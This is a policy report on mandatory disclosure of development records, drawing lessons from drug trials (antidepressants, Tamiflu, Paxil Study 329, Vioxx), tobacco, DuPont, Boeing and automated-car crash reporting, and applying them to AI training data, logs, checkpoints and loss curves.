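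Only people who signed a data use agreement would have access to the most sensitive data. This contract could, for example, forbid any attempt to identify patients. Morten and Kapczynski would give health researchers priority over companies. An agency can't attach such conditions to records it releases under the Freedom of Information Act.

Morten and Kapczynski argue for outside access mainly because regulators miss things. The FDA held data showing signs of Vioxx's danger nearly three and a half years before Merck withdrew the drug. But they don't expect publication to help by itself. Medicine has researchers who know how to analyse trial data, institutions that pay them and journals that publish their work. In a field without these, similar files might go unread. For this reason they prefer the term "data publicity" to "transparency".

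Critics argue that disclosure would discourage companies from investing in new drugs and that the government might have to compensate them for lost property. Morten and Kapczynski reject both claims and maintain that the FDA could act under existing law. Other lawyers think the same law protects the confidentiality of trial data. CSPI (2026), a consumer advocacy group, leans towards Morten and Kapczynski's view but is less sure. It lists 32 ways to make the FDA more open and finds none that definitely needs a new statute, but it thinks clearer statutes would help with 16. Seventeen of the 32 remain from an earlier list of 18 recommendations, so the agency has been slow to use whatever authority it has.

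Even if the FDA adopted the whole plan, outsiders would not have the agency's powers. Kapczynski herself points out that a researcher who finds a gap in published data can't make the company fill it. The plan also makes disclosure automatic only once a drug is approved, so the records of drugs that failed earlier would mostly stay confidential.

### Do closed archives favour large companies?

IFP argues that secrecy, which drug companies usually defend as protection for innovators, also protects big companies from small ones. A large company can search decades of its own applications and FDA letters to see what satisfied the agency before, while a start-up has to hire consultants or guess. Founders told IFP that they would most like to see the manufacturing sections of old applications, which the FDA guards most closely.

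The best evidence comes from an analysis of 766 new drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000. Large companies won approval faster, and familiarity with the regulatory process accounted for 30 to 55% of their advantage. This only partly supports IFP's argument, because familiarity includes experienced staff and working relationships with reviewers, which a start-up can't get from published files. The data are also more than 25 years old.

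AI may widen the gap, because companies can train models on their private archives, while a start-up with no archive has nothing comparable to train on. Novo Nordisk used its own clinical study reports to build a system that drafts new ones. IFP quotes a manager there as saying the time needed fell from 12 weeks to 10 minutes.

IFP proposes a fund that would buy the applications of bankrupt biotech companies and put them online after removing patients' identities. Bankruptcy courts can already approve such sales, so the FDA would not have to release anything. In one case, two complete files sold for $25,000 each, from which IFP estimates that 100 would cost about $2.5 million. One sale is weak evidence of the market price, and sellers may ask for more once they know a fund is buying. The fund would collect only failed companies' files, so start-ups would learn more about what went wrong than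 about what the FDA accepted.

Disclosing information about a product still in development could leave small companies worse off. The AI Now Institute notes that AI start-ups might hesitate to do so because bigger companies could take advantage of the information. Releasing the files of abandoned products avoids most of that risk.

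## What has disclosure of drug records achieved, and where has it failed?

Researchers have sometimes obtained the files of a drug trial and compared them with the journal article doctors had read. These comparisons are the best evidence of what disclosure can achieve, because they measure how much the article left out. There is also good evidence that disclosure has failed, sometimes because the regulator held the crucial records but acted too late, and sometimes because the records were false.

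### Antidepressants in FDA files and in journals

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews et al., 2008) compared the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, with the journal articles about them. For the eight older drugs, the team used paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through the Freedom of Information Act. The reviews of the four newer drugs were on the agency's website.

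The FDA judged each trial by the main outcome that the company had named in advance. It called a trial "positive" if the drug clearly beat the placebo on that outcome. Most "questionable" trials failed on the main outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Journal article agreed with the FDA | Journal article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article found |
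|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. The true success rate was 38 out of 74, or 51%. Missing trials explain about half of the gap. If the journals had omitted the same 23 trials but described the rest accurately, 37 of 51 would have looked successful, or 73%. The remaining 21 percentage points come from the 11 trials that authors misleadingly presented as successes. Nine of those articles left out the disappointing main result, and two put a better result ahead of it.

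The journals also made the drugs look more effective than they were. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between the drug and placebo groups' average scores divided by how widely patients' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. All 12 drugs still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined each drug's trials. The FDA, which had seen the failed trials, had therefore approved drugs that worked, but doctors were prescribing them based on exaggerated evidence.

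The study doesn't show why the articles were missing. Companies may not have submitted them, or journals may have rejected them. The study also excluded articles that pooled several trials, so some of the 23 "unpublished" trials had probably appeared in those.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 others, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The inflation of the average effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

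The improvement was uneven. Five of the six trials that never appeared in a journal tested vilazodone, while all 14 trials of the two newest drugs were published accurately. With only four drugs in the sample, one company's publishing practices can change the result a great deal.

Researchers still present failed trials as successes. Kennedy wrote in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (November 2026) that a leading psychiatry journal had presented a trial of the antidepressant Auvelity as a resounding success after the FDA judged it negative. Kennedy, a doctor, spent more than 200 hours reading FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings to establish this, which few doctors could do for every drug they prescribe.

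### The campaign for the Tamiflu reports

Governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir) partly because they believed it kept people out of hospital. In 2009 reviewers from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, could not confirm this because important trials were unpublished. Roche, the manufacturer, offered the reviewers data if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but they refused. In December 2009 Roche promised to send them full clinical study reports within days.

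The reviewers waited more than three years for the full set. They obtained about 3,200 pages from Roche in 2010 and tens of thousands more from EMA in 2011 through a freedom of information request. Roche released the rest in 2013 after a campaign by the reviewers and the medical journal *The BMJ*.

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues used the reports to review Tamiflu and a similar drug in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014). For Tamiflu, they analysed 20 trials with 9,623 participants. The drug shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and had no significant effect on hospital admissions. For every 22 adults treated, one extra person vomited. Taken preventively, the drug spared about one person in 33 from flu symptoms.

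The study reports also let the reviewers examine how the trials had measured complications. Patients who took Tamiflu reported pneumonia less often, but no trial had defined pneumonia, and the benefit was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials could not settle whether Tamiflu prevents complications. This did not show that the drug was ineffective against them, but governments had spent heavily on it as if its benefit were established.

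Releasing the full trial records did not end the argument over oseltamivir. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later analysis, funded by Roche, which found that the drug helped only patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. The Cochrane reviewers had counted everyone in the trials, including people who turned out to have other infections. Which analysis is more useful to a doctor depends on whether the doctor can test every patient. The two analyses agreed that the drug shortened symptoms by roughly a day or less.

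Regulators had also disagreed, perhaps partly because they held different amounts of data. The FDA had the full study reports and approved a label stating that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial infections. The EMA, which had only partial reports, concluded that the drug did prevent such complications, as did the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.

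### Three counts of suicidal behaviour in one Paxil trial

In 2001 a psychiatry journal published the results of Study 329, in which SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested the antidepressant Paxil (paroxetine) on adolescents. The article concluded that Paxil was safe and effective. An FDA reviewer later wrote that the study "should be considered as a failed trial". Even so, doctors wrote over two million Paxil prescriptions for American minors in a single year, according to figures from New York's attorney general in Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015).

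Outsiders got the records because of lawsuits. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that the attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its results. GSK settled for $2.5 million and agreed to make its trial results public. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) could therefore analyse a complete set of the company's paroxetine trials. Court documents also revealed that a medical communications company had drafted the Study 329 article, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*. A regulator that received only trial data would not have learned this.

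*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) re-analysed the 275-participant trial. GSK had already posted the trial's clinical study report. The company gave the researchers patient-level data through a secure website and, after negotiation, about 77,000 pages of case report forms. The researchers could read the forms only through a remote desktop, which was so slow that they checked the forms of just 93 patients. At least 1,000 pages were missing from those forms.

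The team's calculations of effectiveness matched the company's. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on Paxil and 9.1 on placebo. Chance could easily explain the difference, which was well below the 4 points the protocol treated as meaningful. The original paper had reported significant results for only four outcomes, none of which appeared in the protocol. A reader with the protocol and the study report could have discovered this without any patient's records.

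The harms were harder to find. The number of patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour depended on which account a reader used:

| Account of the trial | Paxil (93 patients) | Imipramine, an older antidepressant (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Re-analysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The company had mostly classified such behaviour as "emotional lability", a term that would alarm few readers. The study report's tables also left out some side effects recorded on the case report forms. The team found 159 side effects on the forms of 31 Paxil patients, but the tables listed 136. A regulator that receives only a company's report would miss errors like these.

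The count of 11 is open to dispute. Le Noury and colleagues included the period when patients were coming off the drug, and they acknowledge that classifying a few cases differently would change the totals. Two of them disclosed that they had worked as experts for plaintiffs in antidepressant lawsuits. The team published its data so that others could check the work.

GSK replied that the risk was widely known and that the label had carried clear warnings for more than a decade, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Analysis of paroxetine trial sparks debate over access to trial data*. The re-analysis came too late to protect the teenagers who took Paxil in the early 2000s. But *Paroxetine and Study 329* (Sasich, 2015) notes that the FDA's website had shown since 1998, three years before the original Study 329 article appeared, that Paxil was not proven safe and effective in children.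 Many doctors evidently either didn't see this or didn't act on it.

The journal has not retracted the article. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article. The journal attached a note of concern in September 2025, after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, and the journal's review was still open in April, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

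### What companies tell investors after a rejection

Lurie and colleagues had access to the FDA rejection letters for their 2015 study because they worked at the agency. They found that the companies' press releases revealed little, and that companies issued none for 11 of the 61 letters. In seven letters the FDA reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one of those companies mentioned it.

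FDA staff later studied "refuse-to-file" letters, which the agency sends when an application is too incomplete to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 of them. Applicants had disclosed only 16 of the letters, and only 35 (about 5%) of the 644 reasons given across all 103. About 84% of the reasons concerned scientific deficiencies, so most of what went undisclosed was not about paperwork. The two studies are unusually direct evidence that companies disclose little bad news voluntarily, though neither measured whether patients or investors lost anything as a result.

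### Missing results and uncollected fines

The duty to post trial results in the US public registry applies to universities and hospitals as well as companies. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, researchers had posted results for 41% within the one-year deadline and for 64% at any time. Companies did better than universities, perhaps because they have staff who handle regulatory paperwork.

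The law allows fines of more than $10,000 for each day of delay. By 2022 the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected, according to Turner and colleagues, who blame a lack of political will. A small university team may have missed the deadline because it was disorganised, and a huge fine would be disproportionate. But people have little reason to report on time if the government almost never imposes the penalty.

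### Vioxx and OxyContin

Merck's painkiller Vioxx is the clearest case in which a regulator had the right records and still failed to prevent harm. In a trial called VIGOR, about 8,000 people with arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. The Vioxx group had more heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen must have protected the heart, which was hard to disprove because nobody in the trial took a placebo.

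The journal article on the VIGOR trial, published in November 2000, counted 17 heart attacks among Vioxx patients. Merck had reported three more to the FDA, which analysed the data and published the full count of 20 in February 2001 for a public meeting of its advisers. The heart findings did not reach the drug's label until April 2002, after long negotiations with Merck, because the FDA had no direct power to order a change. Merck stopped selling Vioxx in September 2004, when a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those taking a placebo. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes.

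In 1995, the FDA approved a label for the opioid OxyContin stating that the pill's slow release "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug. No study supported this claim, and Purdue Pharma had not run a trial to test it. People soon learned to crush the pills to get the whole dose at once, while sales representatives used the claim to reassure doctors. The FDA had the claim removed in 2001, and in 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

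A rule requiring companies to disclose every study would not have helped here, because no study existed. The FDA could have refused to allow the sentence until Purdue tested the claim. That would have been information production in Kapczynski's sense, but the agency did not use its leverage when it was strongest.

### False data from Ranbaxy and in the Tavneos trial

An insider exposed the false data that Ranbaxy, an Indian company, had submitted to the FDA. In 2004 one of its managers, Dinesh Thakur, investigated the company's test results and concluded that staff had invented or altered data for drugs sold in dozens of countries. In some shelf-life studies, staff had run all the tests within a few days instead of several months apart. The tables looked normal, so a reviewer reading them had little chance of noticing.

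Thakur left Ranbaxy and wrote to the FDA in 2005. Inspectors visited a factory early the next year, but the agency did not block imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs until 2008. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013, and the company paid $500 million in fines and settlements. Thakur received about $48 million under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. The FDA took three years to stop the imports even with an insider's guidance, and might have taken much longer without it.

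A more recent case is Tavneos, a drug for a rare blood vessel disease, which the FDA approved in 2021. The agency later found that someone had altered the results of nine patients in the main trial and that some researchers knew who was taking the drug. In April 2026 its drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval, citing false statements in the application and a lack of proven effectiveness. It had also identified 76 cases of liver injury with evidence of a link to the drug, eight of them fatal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*. Amgen, which acquired the drug's developer after the approval, disputed the proposal and commissioned a new assessment of the trial. At the end of June the drug was still on sale in the United States. Reviewers need the original records most when a trial is small, as trials of rare diseases are, because changing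 a few patients' results can then turn failure into success.

### Did disclosure cause the improvements?

The comparisons of files with journal articles measure distortion well but are much weaker evidence about what reduces it. Antidepressant articles became more accurate between the two studies by Turner and colleagues, but companies had to give the FDA all their trial results in both periods, so that duty can't explain the change. Around the same time, leading journals began refusing trials that researchers had not registered in advance, Congress expanded the public registry, and companies faced lawsuits and bad publicity. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part but accept that much of the improvement might have happened without them. The study couldn't separate these causes because it didn't compare antidepressants with similar drugs that the new rules did not cover.

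Researchers also tend to investigate drugs that already look suspicious, so Study 329 and Tamiflu can't show how often a company's files contradict its publications. Nor do the known cases of fraud show how common fraud is, because nobody can count the cases that inspectors and insiders missed. The benefits of disclosure are also hard to count. If a company reports a failed trial honestly because it expects the FDA to check, there is no scandal to study.

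The effect of the records is also hard to separate from that of the FDA's other powers. The agency could reject an antidepressant if the company left out a trial, and that threat may explain its unusually complete files as much as the disclosure rule does. The registry's disclosure rule is weakly enforced, and many of its results are missing. This contrast suggests that the threat matters, but the registry also covers thousands of universities and hospitals that never seek the FDA's approval and may be worse at paperwork.

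## What happened when other industries had to open their files?

Tobacco, chemical, aircraft and car companies have all had to disclose development records, under rules very different from those for drugs. Each case has a different weakness. Tobacco companies disclosed their records decades late, and a chemical company decided for itself what to report. Boeing employees did some of the government's checking of the 737 MAX, and developers of automated cars can withhold important parts of their crash reports from the public.

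| Case | What companies disclose | Who receives it | When | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s | Internal files relevant to the lawsuit | The other side's lawyers, and later the public | Decades after the research | A court can punish them |
| US tobacco law of 2009 | Documents on the health effects of current and future products | The FDA | By deadlines the FDA sets | They can't legally sell the product |
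| US chemicals law | Information that points to a substantial risk | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Immediately | Daily fines |
| US aircraft certification | Evidence that a design meets safety rules | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or company employees acting for it | Before airlines fly the aircraft | The FAA can refuse to certify the design |
| US order on automated driving | Reports of certain crashes | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes an edited version | Within five days for serious crashes | Daily fines |

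### Tobacco lawyers controlled what scientists wrote

Most of what the public knows about cigarette companies' research comes from documents that insiders leaked or that the companies gave up in lawsuits. Minnesota obtained tens of millions of pages before it settled its case in May 1998. Later that year the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general and agreed to put many of the documents online. Bommasani and colleagues cite estimates that the companies had to pay $200 to $240 billion in the agreement's first 25 years.

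These files revealed more about addiction than about lung cancer, which the US Surgeon General had already formally linked to smoking in 1964. In 1963 the top lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product," summing up the companies' public emphasis on uncertainty.

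Tobacco company employees wrote candidly because they expected the documents to stay secret. As the companies came to fear lawsuits, their lawyers took more control over what scientists wrote and kept. In 1985 a Brown & Williamson lawyer wrote that he had advised removing certain research documents from the files as "deadwood" and perhaps shipping them abroad. He added that nobody should make notes about it. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that tobacco lawyers had told scientists which research to do and which to avoid, vetted their papers, and used baseless claims of legal privilege to conceal documents.

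A disclosure law could have a similar effect. If a company expects a regulator to read every memo, it may tell its engineers to discuss bad results by phone. Drug rules reduce this problem by requiring staff to create certain records.

In 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco. The law requires manufacturers to submit all documents created after 22 June 2009 about the health, toxicological, behavioural or physiological effects of their current and future products. It therefore covers research on a product that may never go on sale, and a company can't leave out a study because it considers the result unimportant. But in its first guidance, the FDA asked only for documents from the rest of 2009. Companies also submit the documents to the agency, not to the public. An earlier attempt by Massachusetts to publish the ingredients of each brand had failed in court.

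### DuPont decided what the EPA needed to know

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires less. Under section 8(e), a company must tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The company is the first to judge whether its information meets that standard. If it decides not to report, the EPA may never learn that the information exists.

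From 1951, DuPont used PFOA, a chemical that stays in the human body for years, to make Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia. In a memorandum explaining its case against the company, the EPA (2013) alleges that DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies in 1981 and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. The EPA also alleges that by 1987 DuPont knew tap water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed. It says DuPont reported neither finding.

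In 1997 the agency asked DuPont directly for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, using its powers under the plant's hazardous waste permit. DuPont replied but left out the 1981 data. The EPA did not get that data until March 2001, when it received it from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's files in a lawsuit over contaminated drinking water. In 2004 Bilott also sent the agency blood tests from 12 local residents. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with a national average of about 5.

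DuPont settled in 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a $10.25 million fine, the largest administrative fine in the EPA's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. It also committed $6.25 million to EPA-approved environmental projects. Its annual sales at the time exceeded $25 billion.

The fine was also small compared with the legal maximum. For the 1981 data alone, daily fines over almost 20 years would have added up to $183.8 million. But the EPA doubted that it could win that much. DuPont was ready to argue that the data merely confirmed animal results it had already submitted. If a judge had agreed that the omission did not directly disrupt the agency's work, the maximum would have fallen to $6.1 million. Alternatively, a judge might have counted only the last five years, which would have reduced the maximum to $16.6 million.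 The tap water charge was weaker still, because the EPA had run an amnesty for late reports in the 1990s and left it unclear what companies still had to disclose.

The case may have made DuPont more forthcoming. In May 2006 it told the EPA that it had failed to submit other rat studies, according to the trade publication Reliable Plant. Still, a duty to submit every health study would have covered the 1981 data without anyone having to judge how alarming they were. The drawback is the volume of studies, since American companies have made or imported tens of thousands of chemicals.

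### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The FAA must certify the design of a new aircraft model before airlines can fly it. This requirement did not prevent two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

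*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. It describes how the FAA lets certain Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check designs on the agency's behalf, even though Boeing pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure".

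In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the outcome "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to do so, and the committee considered this a strong argument for a disclosure requirement.

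Boeing also made MCAS look less important than it was. The minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning that presenting it as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later Boeing got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed to this did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

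Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option to buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million.

Better disclosure would not have solved everything, because the committee also blamed the FAA for asking too few questions and for poor communication between its offices. Even Boeing's chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing about the simulator result or that MCAS relied on a single sensor. A company can therefore hold a crucial record that its decision-makers have never seen, and a regulator who only interviews senior managers won't learn about it.

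In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal penalty, to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. By then, Congress had required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. New legal requirements after the crashes considerably delayed the smallest MAX, which the FAA certified in August 2026, according to Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026).

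The FAA still delegates some certification to Boeing, however. Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026) reported in July that Boeing could again certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 planes. The FAA decided this after an eight-month review (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). This authority covers individual planes as they leave the factory, whereas the dangerous version of MCAS was approved as part of the design.

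### Crash reports from automated cars

Carmakers don't need NHTSA's approval to sell a new model in the United States, so the agency depends heavily on what it learns afterwards. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which drive without human supervision, and driver assistance systems, which need a driver to watch the road. The order applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash just because the system switched itself off a moment earlier. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* lists some of the crashes that companies must report, including those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian.

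NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to file their first report of a serious crash, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. They also no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance just because a vehicle needed towing. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) adds that a company need not report a crash that another company has already reported. This should make crashes easier to count, since NHTSA warns that several companies sometimes reported the same crash with different details, but readers could also use a second report to check the first.

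The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* describes a later notice, open for comments until 25 June 2026, under which reporting was still mandatory.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed to handle. Tesla has routinely had its descriptions withheld, while its competitor Waymo has let the public read its own. Outsiders can therefore count Tesla's reported crashes but often can't find out what happened in them.

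The reports have helped the agency notice patterns. In October 2024 it opened an investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software after four reports of crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Outside researchers have used the data too. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated or driver assistance systems with about 35,000 crashes of ordinary cars. They found the automated vehicles did better in most situations but worse at dawn and dusk and when turning.

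Crash counts are hard to compare between companies because companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive. Without mileage, nobody can tell whether a company with 50 crashes has more dangerous cars than one with 10. Companies can also report only the crashes they know about, so a company whose cars automatically send it crash data may look worse than one that waits for customers to complain.

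A report can also mislead by leaving something out. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The company later paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case. Cruise suffered much more when California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash. California could do this because, unlike NHTSA, the state requires a permit.

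### Do these histories support disclosure rules for AI?

Bommasani and colleagues use the histories of tobacco, energy and the internet to argue that AI developers should disclose more and that independent experts should check what they disclose. They say they looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and that they don't assume AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies.

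DuPont and Boeing are further evidence that companies keep quiet about serious dangers. It is less clear that earlier disclosure would have changed policy. After the Surgeon General's report in 1964, Congress required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs, partly because the companies lobbied against anything stronger. The oil companies' climate projections agreed with those of independent academics, so governments could have acted without seeing the companies' work. Political resistance probably caused much of the delay on both tobacco and climate.

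The internet example has the same problem. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, and in 1988 a graduate student's program compromised 5 to 10% of the connected machines in a day. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that it is easier to build in safety early. That is plausible, but researchers had already publicly described weaknesses in computer security, so secrecy was not the main obstacle.

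Supporters of mandatory disclosure also expect it to protect responsible AI developers from lawsuits. The history of tobacco offers some support for this, but it won't reassure the public, because cigarette companies used the warnings on their packs to argue in court that smokers had known the risks.

Some commenters on a draft fairly objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies were, since many already publish safety reports. But a company can disclose a great deal and still withhold the most important part. When DuPont sent the EPA 41 boxes of documents about PFOA during the legal case, the agency already had most of the contents. The material it lacked included three toxicity studies that DuPont should have reported.

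Bommasani and colleagues also give three examples of successful regulation: pesticides, building codes and seat belts. Each involves requirements beyond disclosure. A pesticide maker must register its product before selling it, a builder has to follow the code, and a carmaker has to install the belts. The examples are better evidence that an industry can thrive under binding safety rules than that disclosure alone makes products safer.

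## Which records would show how an AI system was built and tested?

Training and testing an AI model produces many records. Software logs some automatically, and staff write others, such as the memo explaining why the company released a model. A regulator needs to know what each kind of record can show, and how much damage a leak would do, before it demands these records.

### Data, training logs and saved versions

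A record of data sources lists where the training material came from, how the company filtered it and how much of each kind went into training. It can show whether the model was trained on pirated books, private medical files or the questions in a test the model later passed.

Data records can also help explain why models improve. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on the public data sets and training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. The largest training run used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, so the proportions may differ for leading models. A list of data sources can't show what a model learned from them. Companies guard these lists closely because competitors could copy the data mixture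 and copyright owners could use the lists in court.

In a training plan, a company sets out what it intends to build, how much compute it will use and when it will stop to run tests. The training logs record what happened, including crashes and any changes engineers made partway through. A regulator could compare the two to spot a skipped test, much as FDA reviewers compare a trial with its protocol. Neither document shows what the finished model can do, and together they contain nearly enough information to reproduce it.

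Engineers also save copies of the model during and after training. With a saved copy, a regulator could repeat an old test or run one that nobody had thought of at the time. It could also find out whether post-training had removed a dangerous ability or only trained the model to refuse to use it.

To use saved copies of models, the regulator would need to know how the copies are related. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that most of the company's models are modifications of one another. OpenAI keeps this family tree secret, so outsiders have to guess whether a test of one model applies to the next. Saved copies are probably the most sensitive records, since anyone who steals the weights has the product.

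### What a loss curve measures

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published a record that AI developers rarely share, the pretraining loss of successive models. Pretraining is the initial training run, and the loss measures how well the resulting model predicts text it has never seen. The model reads the text one small piece, or token, at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the one that came second, and so on for N tokens, then:

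loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the total, and one it gave a 10% chance adds 2.30, so a lower loss is better. Researchers sometimes report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7, the same uncertainty as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

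In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI published test results for 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic also published its own curve on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

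A regulator could use such a curve to notice a sudden acceleration, but the curve covers only pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards the model for good answers. The loss also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Anyone who relied on the curve alone would have concluded that OpenAI made almost no progress in that time.

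Loss curves from different companies are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different samples. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, so a curve can't show how much improvement remains. A company could also manipulate its curve. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z. A model trained that way would predict ordinary text badly, and its high loss would make it look weak.

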